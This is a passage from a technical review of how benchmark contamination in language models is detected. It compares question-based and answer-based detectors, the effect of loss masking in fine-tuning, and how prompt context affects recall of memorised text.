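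This problem is hard to see from the F1 scores, which are 0.67 for CDD and 0.23 for LogProber on MMLU at the lowest learning rate. A detector that flags every item also gets 0.67 when half the items are contaminated, so CDD's higher score isn't evidence that it detected contamination. LogProber flagged 13 questions, and all 13 were leaked. The chance of that would have been about 1 in 12,000 if it had picked 13 of the 200 questions at random. So on the multiple-choice questions, only the question-based detector provided any evidence of contamination, and it did so even with the weakest training.

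This does not show that memorised questions are easier to detect than memorised letters, because CDD was not a fair test for the letters. A higher threshold would help a little. With one-letter answers, CDD's peakedness estimates the probability of the model's most likely letter, so a threshold of 0.9 would flag only the questions on which the model is very confident. But the model could answer some of those without having seen them.

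### A strict detector and a lenient one

Only the code results could support the claim, and there LogProber applied a much stricter standard for flagging an item than CDD did. LogProber flagged no clean items in any of its six runs. CDD flagged at least 45 of the 100 clean problems in each of its three runs on code.

A strict detector needs a stronger trace of training than a lenient one. Lowering the learning rate weakens the trace, so the strict detector should fail first even if the model learned the questions and answers equally well. This would explain the results without any difference in context.

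LogProber's threshold can miss a great deal of learning. For example, every token in a 100-token question might have a log-probability of −2 before fine-tuning and −0.3 afterwards, which means the model's probability for each token rises from about 14% to 74%. The Safe Score falls from 4.6 to 2.7, but this is still far above the threshold of 1, so LogProber reports no contamination. If clean questions still scored near 4.6, a threshold of 3.5 would separate them from questions like this one.

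AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but the published results include only accuracy, precision, hit rate and F1. A single hit rate and false-alarm rate only loosely constrain the AUROC. For code at the lowest learning rate, it could be anywhere from about 52% to 99% for CDD and from 1% to 100% for LogProber. LogProber's could be as high as 100% because the 99 leaked problems it missed may all have had lower Safe Scores than every clean problem. The results are therefore consistent with the question being much worse or much better evidence than the answer.

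Even with AUROC values for both, the comparison would not isolate the effect of context, because LogProber and CDD examine different parts of the item and use different measures. LogProber measures how probable a text is, while CDD measures how much the model's answers vary. Isolating the effect would require the same measure for both parts. For example, one could record the log-probability of every token in the question and the correct solution, before and after fine-tuning, and check whether the gain grows with the token's distance from the start. Yax and colleagues already computed these numbers for the questions to run LogProber, so adding the solutions would have needed little extra work.

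The experiment also covers only one model family, Qwen2.5, which may behave differently from others. MMLU has been public since 2020, so some of the supposedly clean questions may have been in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. This would make the clean and leaked groups more alike and both detectors look worse than they are.

### An opposite result with small models

Sela also used question-and-answer training, with 100 leaked and 100 clean items for two of his three benchmarks and 32 of each for the third. His models were much smaller, at 70 to 410 million parameters. He chose the best threshold for each condition instead of using CDD's default, and he also reported AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

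The table shows the AUROC for the largest model after three epochs of fine-tuning with ten copies of each leaked item. GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematical problems. An adapter's rank determines how many parameters it has. The rank 8 adapter has about 0.2% as many parameters as the model, and the rank 256 adapter has about 6%.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | CDD (answer) | Perplexity (question) | Min-20% (question) |
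|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Adapter, rank 8 | 50% | 86% | 83% |
| GSM8K | Adapter, rank 256 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| GSM8K | Whole model | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| HumanEval | Adapter, rank 8 | 50% | 66% | 71% |
| HumanEval | Adapter, rank 256 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| HumanEval | Whole model | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| MATH | Adapter, rank 8 | 50% | 78% | 81% |
| MATH | Adapter, rank 256 | 85% | 100% | 100% |
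| MATH | Whole model | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The question-based scores outperform CDD in every row. With the smallest adapter, the lightest training here, CDD does no better than guessing, while the question-based scores still detect the leak fairly often. Yax and colleagues found the reverse at their lowest learning rate.

Sela's printed examples show why CDD fails. After training with the rank-8 adapter, the model gives a different wrong answer each time it attempts a leaked GSM8K problem, even though it trained on that problem ten times per epoch. Peakedness is close to zero for both leaked and clean problems, so no threshold can separate them. On code, Qwen2.5's answers to clean problems are often so similar that CDD flags them as leaked.

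The difference in size makes it hard to apply this result to Qwen2.5. Sela warns against extrapolating to larger models, and notes that a rank-8 adapter has about 4 million parameters on a 7-billion-parameter model but only 98,000 on his smallest one. Larger models may well memorise answers that small models can only guess after the same training. But his results rule out a general rule that light training on both question and answer is easiest to detect in the answer. In his models, even the lightest training made the questions measurably less surprising.

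## Does fine-tuning teach the model the question at all?

Fine-tuning often doesn't teach the model the question, because ordinary instruction tuning leaves the question out of the loss. This can make a model memorise the answer better than the question, even without any difference in context. In the Qwen2.5 experiment and in Sela's work with small models, however, every token of the question counted in the loss.

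### What the mask removes

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes between a token's role as a target, which the model learns to predict, and its role as context for later predictions. The loss mask removes only the target role.

Some researchers use this separation on purpose. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) sets the loss to zero on dangerous passages in pretraining documents but leaves them visible to the model. The model should be able to respond sensibly to such text without learning to write it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) masks a special marker token in the same way. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, the model trained with the mask was markedly safer than an otherwise identical one trained without it, for reasons that are still poorly understood.

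The mask doesn't hold the question's probability fixed, because the model uses the same parameters to predict every token. Let **q** be the gradient of log p(question), which is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the question's probability fastest. Let **a** be the same for log p(answer | question). For one small step of gradient descent with learning rate η, answer-only training gives:

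change in log p(question) ≈ η × (**q** · **a**)

The dot product is positive if the two directions roughly agree and negative if they conflict, so the question can become more or less likely as a side effect. Question-and-answer training adds a second term:

change in log p(question) ≈ η × (**q** · **q** + **q** · **a**)

The new term is the squared length of **q**, which is never negative. It is the only part that reliably makes the question more likely, and the mask removes it.

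### One set of puzzles, four kinds of training

Yax and colleagues tested the effect of the mask with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short psychology puzzles, several of which invite a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, although many people say 10p.

The classic puzzles are all over the web, so most models' training data already includes them. Yax and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 1 7B, a Meta model, on seven reworded versions that appeared after its release. In one, a scarf costs €210 more than a hat, the two cost €220 together, and the task is to find the price of the hat. Before any fine-tuning, LogProber gave the classic puzzles an average Safe Score of −0.40 and the reworded ones 2.64. Both averages were on the correct side of its threshold of 1.

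They then fine-tuned four copies of the model on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. They added no puzzles to the data for one copy. For each of the other three, they added every puzzle ten times and trained for three epochs, for a total of 30 exposures per puzzle. Leaked items made up about 0.13% of the data, compared with half in the Qwen2.5 experiment.

| Training on the puzzles | Safe Score of the questions | Accuracy on the puzzles |
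|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | Moderate |
| Question-and-answer | −0.83 | High |
| Answer-only | No sign of contamination | High |
| Question-only | Clear sign of contamination | No improvement |

The model in the answer-only row had each complete question in its context 30 times and learned to answer it, but LogProber found no trace of the question.

The experiment used only seven puzzles and one model, but the effect is very large. A Safe Score of 2.98 corresponds to an area of about 20, and −0.83 to an area of about 0.4. The setup made the questions easier to learn in one respect. The loss on the Alpaca examples covers only the response, so the puzzles were the only texts whose opening words the model was trained to predict. If the questions appeared on a web page or in a larger leak, the model would also be trained on thousands of other openings, which would make each question's first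 words harder to learn.

### Combining a question-based and an answer-based detector

These results suggest that an outsider could work out what kind of training took place by running both types of detector. Yax and colleagues discuss the four possible outcomes:

| Question-based detector | Answer-based detector | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the item | Flags the item | Training on question and answer, or training on the question alone by a model that is confident of its answer anyway |
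| Flags the item | Does not | Training on the question alone |
| Does not | Flags the item | Answer-only training, or a model that is simply confident |
| Does not | Does not | No contamination |

Their results include an exception to the third row. At the lowest learning rate, LogProber missed nearly all the leaked programming problems that CDD flagged, although the model had trained on both the questions and the answers. Sela's smallest adapters are an exception to the second row. They were also trained on both the questions and the answers, but only the question-based scores detected the leak.

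The last row is also too optimistic, because both detectors can miss weak training. On multiple-choice tests with one-letter answers, CDD flags nearly everything at its default settings, so only the first and third rows can occur. The table is a reasonable guide when the answers are long and the training was strong enough for each detector to pick up whatever the loss covered, though an outsider usually can't know whether the training was that strong.

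Yax and colleagues expect CDD to do much better than LogProber after answer-only training, but they did not run it on the puzzles. (They expect the same after question-only training, which is hard to square with their results, because LogProber detected that training and there was no trained answer for CDD to find.)

### Scoring the question and the answer in the same model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, compared the two parts of each item more directly, using the same scores on both. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason at length before answering, with a loss on the responses only. The training data contained 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies each of 622 questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with responses written by a stronger reasoning model. Each question therefore appeared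 15 times over five epochs. The other half of each benchmark served as non-members.

The model learned something from the leaked items. Its accuracy on the six benchmarks averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after fine-tuning on ordinary examples alone.

Wang and colleagues had the model write eight new responses to each question and averaged their scores, rather than scoring the text from the training data, which an outsider would rarely have. The table gives the average AUROC over the six benchmarks. Max-20% is the average log-probability of the most predictable fifth of the tokens. Both reference scores use another reasoning model, Bespoke-Stratos-7B, as the baseline.

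| Score | Question | Response | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 52.2% | 75.5% | 65.7% |
| Min-20% | 49.0% | 75.0% | 63.2% |
| Max-20% | 58.7% | 69.8% | 69.5% |
| Reference, by subtraction | 48.2% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| Reference, by division | 47.5% | 89.1% | 77.9% |

Most scores are close to guessing when computed on the question, but the best score on the response ranks a member above a non-member nine times out of ten. Adding the question to the response mostly lowers the AUROC. We would expect this if the question's tokens carried no signal, because some questions are more predictable than others whether or not the model trained on them, and this variation adds noise.

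A lack of context can't account for the low scores on the questions. Wang and colleagues also gave the model the first 80% of each question and measured how closely its continuation matched the rest. If the model had learned the questions and only lacked the context to begin them, this test should have revealed it, but the AUROC was 52.8%. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with nine copies of each leaked item instead of three. The loss score on the responses reached 85.3%, and the completion test only 55.9%. (The completion test is somewhat fragile, because a model given less than 80% of the question tended to start answering it.)

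The results don't support the conjecture about context either, because fine-tuning computed no loss on the question tokens and the model had learned little of the question that context could help it recall.

Some of the benchmarks are very small. The two sets from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) have 30 problems each, split into 15 members and 15 non-members. The next table compares the loss score on the question with the loss score on the reasoning part of the response. The last column gives the standard deviation of the AUROC, in percentage points, for a detector that only guesses.

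| Benchmark | Members | Question | Reasoning in the response | Spread from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 337 | 47% | 71% | 2 |
| Minerva Math | 136 | 56% | 70% | 4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 99 | 54% | 67% | 4 |
| AMC 2023 | 20 | 52% | 83% | 9 |
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 46% | 75% | 11 |
| AIME 2025 | 15 | 58% | 85% | 11 |

The averages give each benchmark equal weight, so 15 AIME problems count as much as 337 from OlympiadBench. For example, Max-20% on the question averages 58.7%, largely because of AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, but gets 49% on OlympiadBench. The main result still holds on OlympiadBench alone, where the response gives a clear signal and the question gives none.

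A bigger limitation is that the questions and responses differ in more than the mask. The responses are long chains of reasoning, and each score averages eight of them, so it is less noisy than a score from one short question. Wang and colleagues also had no run in which the question counted in the loss. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of mathematical training in Bangla, makes the general point that if the mask changes along with something else, it is impossible to tell which had the effect. The Cognitive Reflection Test experiment isolates the mask better because it kept the puzzles and the model the same and mainly changed which tokens counted. It used only seven puzzles, though, whereas Wang and colleagues found the expected pattern on hundreds of questions.

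The answer's advantage is not permanent, since Wang and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning weakens the signal in the responses.

### Training with the question in the loss

An outsider can't assume that a developer masked the questions. Recent work has found that including the question in the loss sometimes makes the model better, which gives developers a reason not to mask it. Masking is still standard practice, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and developers of released models report using it, as in the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025).

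*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* tested 35 combinations of loss weights on the prompt and the response across five base models and three datasets, for a total of 525 fine-tuned models. Ordinary answer-only training did not give the best average performance for any of the 15 pairs of model and dataset. The best weights improved on it by a relative 6.5% or so. This figure probably overstates the benefit, because it compares the best of 35 settings, chosen on the same benchmarks, with a single fixed setting. Full weight on both the prompt and the response was best for only one of the 15 pairs.

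*Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) compared two runs that differed only in whether the loss included the prompt. The average score was 39.4 with the prompt and 38.7 without it. When English and French were excluded, the gap was wider, at 31.8 against 29.7. The differences are small and come from single runs, but on that basis the researchers kept the prompt in the loss in their later experiments. Anyone testing those later models for contamination should expect the questions to have left a trace.

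The effect on the questions themselves is more relevant here. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* measured the average log-probability per token of training prompts and responses, before and after fine-tuning on Tülu-v2, a large instruction dataset. It found three things:

- Before fine-tuning, the base models already gave the prompts lower probabilities than the responses.
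- After training on the responses alone, the prompts became less likely than before. The responses hardly changed, except in Mistral 7B.
- With the best weights, which usually included the prompt, the prompts became more likely, and in the Llama and Gemma models they came close to the responses.

The first finding is a reason not to infer too much from a question the model predicts poorly, because prompts were harder to predict than responses before the models had trained on any of these items. The second finding matches the case in which the gradients of the question and the answer conflict. However, the models saw each example only once, and the analysis did not include comparable prompts from outside the training data. The shifts may therefore apply to prompts in general and provide little evidence of whether the models memorised particular ones.

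Diffusion language models make it even easier to separate the effect of training on the question from the effect of context. They learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, rather than predicting text from left to right, so the first word of a question can have as much context as the last. In principle, such a model could reconstruct a question from its answer. But *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning usually hides tokens only in the response, so the model gets no training in reconstructing the prompt. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for 12 epochs with tokens hidden in both prompts and responses. Measuring how well this model recalls the beginnings of its training prompts would be a good test of whether position affects recall when the available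 context doesn't depend on position.

### Can a masked question still be recovered?

The gradient formula allows a masked question to become more likely as a side effect, and some evidence suggests that this happens.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered training prompts from models whose post-training data is public. They gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn in a chat, and the model generated a user's question and usually an answer. The researchers then searched the fine-tuning data for the closest match to each output. Almost none of the 100,000 outputs matched a training example nearly word for word. When they compared meanings instead, using numerical representations of the texts, they found at least ten times as many matches.

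In one example of such a match, the model produced an arithmetic question from the training data with the right wording and answer, but four of the five answer options had different numbers. This is good evidence that the model learned the kind of question. The altered options would score as surprising on a detector like LogProber, which depends on the exact tokens.

Unless OLMo 2's fine-tuning masked the prompts, as is usual, the result does not show that masked prompts can be recovered. Even if it did mask them, the model could have learned the prompts elsewhere. Barbero and colleagues found that the model was much more likely to reproduce examples that resembled text in its earlier training data, which is not masked.

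Barbero and colleagues' second experiment tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a version of Qwen2.5 trained by reinforcement learning. This training rewards the model for its responses and has no term for predicting the question. The model still reproduced some training questions word for word. Many training questions also became more likely than they had been under the original Qwen2.5, some rising from a likelihood of 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. They found this surprising and did not identify the mechanism.

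A comparison with similar questions that were not in the fine-tuning data would help. If their likelihood rose as much, the model had only become better at writing mathematics problems in general. Qwen2.5 may also have seen some of the fine-tuning questions in pretraining, which could explain the exact copies.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied a similar problem in medical privacy. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from German hospital letters. Patients' and doctors' names appeared in the letters but not in the texts that the models learned to produce. Fine-tuning made Llama 3.2 1B noticeably more confident about the names, but it had little effect on whether the model would reproduce them:

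| Llama 3.2 1B, given the 50 tokens before each name | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Names reproduced | 1 | 0.8 (average of five runs) |
| Names reproduced when the prompt also gives the first letter | 25 | 46 (average of five runs) |
| Different names among these | 15 | 14 (average of five runs) |

With the first letter as a hint, the fine-tuned model got more answers right by repeating the same few names more often. Larger models behaved inconsistently. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, reproduced 83 names with this hint before fine-tuning and 48 afterwards. Szep and colleagues also found that the models memorised names in document headers, which were among the most frequent, only at a learning rate about ten times as high.

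Fine-tuning can raise or lower the probability of text that appears only in the input. But these studies of prompts and names mostly compare the same training text before and after fine-tuning. Detection depends on differences between members and non-members, and Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between them in the questions. The side effects may therefore not help anyone identify which questions a developer trained on, even if they are real.

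### Questions without answers on the web

Pretraining, by contrast, normally has no loss mask, so the model is trained to predict every word of a web page, including any question on it. The page may not include the answer.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, measured how often this happens. They built a search index for 46 terabytes of web text and searched it for questions from 24 benchmarks. They counted a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared somewhere in a corpus. A language model then sorted the matches into four types. The table gives each type's share of the contaminated questions in three corpora: the Pile, an older pretraining dataset; DCLM-baseline, a large filtered one; and an unfiltered web crawl from January 2025.

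| What the matching text contains | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text that happens to match | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Between a tenth and a third of the contaminated questions therefore amount to question-only training. One of these asks for the best unit for distances between galaxies and appears with all four options, but without the correct one marked. Benchmark questions are on the web because many benchmarks took them from websites, other quizzes and datasets copy them, and blogs and papers quote them as examples, which don't need to include the answer.

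Xu and colleagues searched using the questions, so they could not find pages that give an answer without its question. They did this because a question is usually long enough to identify the item, but an answer may be only a letter or a number.

Yax and colleagues argue that the clean MMLU questions in the Qwen2.5 experiment were probably not in the model's pretraining data, because LogProber flagged none of them. But Xu and colleagues found 27.7% of a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions in DCLM-baseline and 13.5% in the January 2025 crawl. Qwen2.5's pretraining data may differ, but the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a question wasn't in it. LogProber missed 87 of 100 MMLU questions that the model had trained on 500 times at the lowest learning rate, so it could easily miss a question that appeared on a few web pages.

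A flag from a question-based detector does not necessarily mean that the benchmark score is inflated. Xu and colleagues suggest that exposure to a question without its answer could raise scores. But in the Cognitive Reflection Test experiment, 30 exposures to the questions alone did not improve the model's accuracy, although seven puzzles are too few to rule out a small effect.

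## Does the text that comes before a token make it easier to recall?

Earlier text makes a token easier to recall if the same text came before it in training. When a model has trained on both the question and the answer, the answer is therefore easier to recall than the question's first words. The difference between the answer and the rest of the question should be small, because most question tokens also have plenty of text before them.

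### What it costs to identify the question

In the Qwen2.5 experiment, each leaked item made up 100 of the 20,000 training examples, or one in 200. Imagine a model that has learned this training set perfectly and gives each text exactly the probability with which it occurs. Before the first word, nothing indicates which example is coming, so a particular leaked question can have a probability of only 1/200:

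log p(question) = −ln 200 ≈ −5.3

log p(answer | question) = 0

The tokens that distinguish the question from the other examples have a total surprise of 5.3 nats, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. If half of the examples began with "Which", that word would contribute ln 2, or 0.7 nats, and later words would contribute the other 4.6. Once the opening has identified the question, the model can predict every remaining token with certainty, including the answer.

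More training can't remove this loss. Even if a model divided all its probability among the 100 leaked questions, its loss would still average at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, per question.

The loss in log-likelihood is the same for long and short questions, so it lowers an average over tokens more when the question is short. The table shows how much it lowers two of the likelihood scores if it falls on one or two tokens and the model predicts all the others with certainty.

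| Length of question | Loss score (all tokens) | Min-20% (least likely fifth) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | −0.53 | −2.65 |
| 25 tokens | −0.21 | −1.06 |
| 50 tokens | −0.11 | −0.53 |
| 100 tokens | −0.05 | −0.26 |

Averaged over 100 tokens, the surprise is only 0.05 nats per token, which corresponds to an average probability of about 95%. This is far less than the surprise of an unfamiliar question, which can easily be 2 nats per token. The effect matters for short questions and for detectors that depend on a few surprising tokens. LogProber is one of these detectors only if its sorting step puts the most surprising tokens first.

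The identification cost also can't explain the result that puzzled Yax and colleagues, because the cost is the same at every learning rate, while LogProber failed only at the lowest. The context explanation still depends on the assumption that some memories show only after a long context.

### Longer prompts bring out more memorised text

Such memories exist, at least after pretraining. The classic evidence comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They studied the GPT-Neo models, which have up to 6 billion parameters and trained on the Pile. They took about 500,000 sequences from the Pile, gave a model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and checked whether greedy decoding produced those 50 tokens exactly. The largest model succeeded on 33% of the sequences when it had 50 tokens of context and on 65% when it had 450. (These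 rates are high because the sample deliberately included many heavily repeated texts.)

In this design, the longer prompts came from longer sequences, which might have been easier to memorise. To control for this, Carlini and colleagues took sequences of between 100 and 500 tokens that all occurred equally often in the training data, and varied the prompt length for each sequence length. The success rates for short and long sequences were almost identical at any given prompt length, so the improvement came from the additional context.

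Some of the benefit of a longer context comes from better guessing rather than memory. In a random sample from the Pile, GPT-2 XL, which had trained on a different dataset, was nearly twice as accurate on the ends of 1,000-token sequences as on the ends of 100-token ones. But it succeeded on only about 2% of the long sequences, compared with 7% for the largest GPT-Neo model, which had trained on the Pile, so most of what GPT-Neo reproduced was probably memorised.

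Context doesn't guarantee recall either. Carlini and colleagues also tested T5, a family of models that fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides. They deleted 15% of each sequence's tokens at random. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters restored all the missing tokens in only 3.5% of the sequences that had occurred 100 times in training. A GPT-Neo model of similar size, given 150 tokens of context, completed 53.6% of such sequences. The comparison is loose because the models had different training data and tasks, but T5 clearly didn't lack context. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* makes the related point that a longer prompt can raise the probability of a memorised passage but can't reveal memorisation where there is none.

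### The context has to match the training data

Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, distinguished a passage's own text from other text in the prompt. They drew about 49,400 passages from the Pile's web pages and measured the probability that three models gave to a 32-token continuation. They counted a passage as exposed if the continuation's log-probability was above −16, an average of about 61% per token. They varied how many of the passage's own tokens came before the continuation, and in some runs also put a retrieved document before those tokens.

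The table gives the number of exposed passages. The unrelated document was the one in the collection least similar to the passage.

| Model | Document in front | 32 tokens of the passage | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 116 | 384 | 659 |
| Llama 3 8B | Unrelated | 106 | 384 | 665 |
| OLMo 2 7B | None | 87 | 325 | 582 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Unrelated | 80 | 319 | 580 |
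| Falcon 7B | None | 44 | 285 | 571 |
| Falcon 7B | Unrelated | 44 | 275 | 568 |

Increasing the prompt from 32 to 128 tokens of the passage multiplied the number of exposed passages by 6 to 13. Adding an unrelated document hardly changed the number, but it changed which passages were exposed, mainly when the prompt contained little of the passage. For Llama, of the passages exposed with the document, without it, or both, 72% were exposed both ways at 32 tokens and 93% at 128. Nearly all the changes were in passages that had already been close to the threshold.

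A few passages crossed the threshold only when extra text came before them. For example, Llama assigned a much higher probability to the next lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" when the poem's opening came after a document that included a forum question about words for people who love silence.

Not all the growth with prompt length is recall. Satvaty and colleagues print an example in which a forum post repeats itself, so the 64-token prompt already contains the whole continuation. A model could copy it without having seen the post before, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain something to copy. Their experiment does not include a comparison with passages the model had not seen, which would show how much of the growth comes from copying.

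They also found that a chat template, the fixed markers around each turn of a conversation, substantially lowered recall in all three models. The template puts the marker that opens the assistant's turn between the passage and its continuation, where the training text had none. The words before the marker are the same as in training, so a small mismatch right before the target can matter more than a whole document further back.

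This suggests that the prompts in the Qwen2.5 experiment were not ideal for recalling answers, because they included an instruction to stop after the answer, which the training examples did not contain. CDD still flagged nearly all the leaked programming problems, so either the mismatch had little effect on recall or CDD's threshold was too lenient to reveal the effect.

The position of the prompt may also matter. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that short prompts at the very start of the context window, the span of text a model can process at once, are best at triggering word-for-word recall. Recall drops sharply when the same text appears later in the window. The paper attributes this to models relying heavily on early tokens to retrieve what follows.

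This complicates the idea that a question's opening is a weak spot, because the first words may be hard to predict and still be the best cue for everything after them. Satvaty and colleagues also pushed passages further into the window by putting unrelated documents before them, but this had little effect on the number of passages exposed. The sharp drop may therefore depend on the text's position during training, or on how strongly the model memorised it.

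### When more context lowers confidence

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, went further and used the harm from extra context as a detector. Their method, CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), gives a score to a whole dataset:

1. Measure the average log-probability of each item's tokens with nothing in front.
2. Put another item, chosen at random from the same dataset, in front and measure again. Repeat this with five random choices and average the change.
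3. Report the share of items whose average log-probability fell.

Placing another example from the same dataset before a text usually helps a model predict the text if it hasn't trained on that dataset, because the example shows the format, vocabulary and style. A model that has trained on the dataset has already learned these, and the example tends to lower its confidence. On models with known training data, CoDeC separated datasets they had trained on from newer ones with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for the loss score. These figures are for whole datasets, which are much easier to tell apart than single items. Zawalski and colleagues also fine-tuned four models on each of ten datasets, and the CoDeC score rose above 90% every time.

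Zawalski and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the wrong context disrupts recall of memorised sequences, but they also offer other explanations. One is that the model has nothing left to learn from the example. Another is that heavily trained models are in a fragile state, in which any new signal makes their predictions worse.

Their own results show that the drop can occur even when the model hasn't memorised the item. When they fine-tuned a Pythia model on MMLU, it also got a high score on MMLU questions outside the fine-tuning data. It had apparently learned what MMLU questions look like. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset. Its confidence fell even when the text in front was identical to the item, because its chat training made it tend to end the text and start a conversation.

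CoDeC also leaves out the first ten tokens of each item, to avoid the effect of switching from one text to another. This is sensible for a detector, but these tokens matter most to the context explanation. CoDeC shows that extra text can make a model worse at predicting the rest of an item, but provides no evidence on whether context would help it predict the first ten tokens.

### Completing a question from its first part

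A more direct approach is to give a model the beginning of a question and compare how well it recalls the rest of the question with how well it recalls the answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for several models in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, without fine-tuning them on the test questions. Any memorisation must therefore come from the models' original training, mostly pretraining. Alibaba hasn't disclosed which questions were in Qwen2.5's original training data.

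One question from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematical problems, asks how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

The table gives the results on all 500 problems with greedy decoding and no chat template. An exact completion has to reproduce the entire rest of the question, but a right answer only needs the correct final value.

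| Model | Share of the question given | Exact completions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80% | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60% | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40% | 39.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 40.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 21.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 8.2% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
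| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions in LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, when given the first 60% of each. This is good evidence that it had memorised many of the MATH-500 questions and wasn't just good at guessing how mathematical questions end.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two success rates differ by no more than about two percentage points. The context explanation predicts roughly this, because the later part of the question and the answer both follow a long context. But for Qwen2.5-7B, right answers are about ten percentage points more common than exact completions at every length. The measures also differ in difficulty. A model fails the completion test if it changes a single word, even if the changed question has the same answer, but it can get the answer right by solving the problem.

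The base version of Llama is a poor baseline for how often a model finds the answer without recalling the question, because it solved only 1.6% of the problems even with the full text. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a better baseline, since it answered 43.6% of the problems correctly with the full text and 7.4% with only the first 40%. A model can therefore answer some partial questions correctly with little sign of memorisation.

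The rise in exact completions from 39.2% to 65.8% also overstates the effect of context, because a longer prompt leaves fewer words to get right. If greedy decoding reproduces a question from its first 40%, it should also do so from its first 60%, because it has already generated the same text up to that point. The extra successes at 60% are then questions where the model's first mistake was in the text that the longer prompt supplied. The longer prompt may not have made the endings of these questions any easier to recall.

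These experiments show that a model can recall much of a question's wording once it has the beginning. A detector that scores the whole question should benefit from this as much as one that scores the answer. The experiments do not test recall of the opening words, because even the shortest prompt contains 40% of the question.

### Are the first words learned more slowly?

The context explanation would be stronger if tokens with little context also took longer to learn. A weakly trained model might then learn the answer but not the opening of the question.

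Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models*, measured how the loss at each position changes during pretraining. They trained small models on the Pile and tested them on unseen sequences of 1,024 tokens. At nearly every stage of training, the average loss at position i fitted a simple curve:

loss at position i = a₀ / (1 + a₁ × i) + a₂

Here a₂ is the loss that the curve approaches as the context grows, a₀ sets how much higher the loss is at the beginning, and a₁ sets how quickly that difference shrinks. With invented values of 4 for a₀, 0.1 for a₁ and 3 for a₂, the loss would be 6.6 nats at the first token, 5.0 at the tenth and 3.4 at the hundredth. Most of the extra loss would be gone well before the end of a long question.

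After an early period, a₀ and a₁ stopped changing much and only a₂ kept falling, so the loss fell by about the same amount at every position. Tokens with little context still had a higher loss, but the model improved on them just as fast. Xiong and colleagues fixed a₀ and a₁ in the later part of their formula because the values fluctuated, so the formula alone is weak evidence for this pattern. However, they also checked the measured losses, which fell almost uniformly across positions.

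This is evidence about general skill at predicting unseen text, and memorising a particular item may work differently. The loss function used in fine-tuning gives some reason to expect that a model will learn low-probability tokens faster at first. The model turns a raw score for each possible token into a probability. If the correct token has probability p, one training example pushes its raw score up in proportion to 1 − p, so an opening word with a probability of 0.01 gets about ten times the push of a late word with a probability of 0.9.

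The difficulty for opening words is competition. Every training example starts from the same empty context, and each one pushes its own first word up and the others down. The pushes balance when each word's probability matches its frequency, which leaves the identification cost of 5.3 nats. After a distinctive opening, no other example has the same context, and nothing opposes the push until the probability approaches 1. (This is a simplification, because the model uses the same parameters in every context.)

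On this account, the model's recall of the first words soon reaches a limit that further training can't change. This limit doesn't apply to later words, whether they belong to the question or the answer.

### Predictions that would identify the cause

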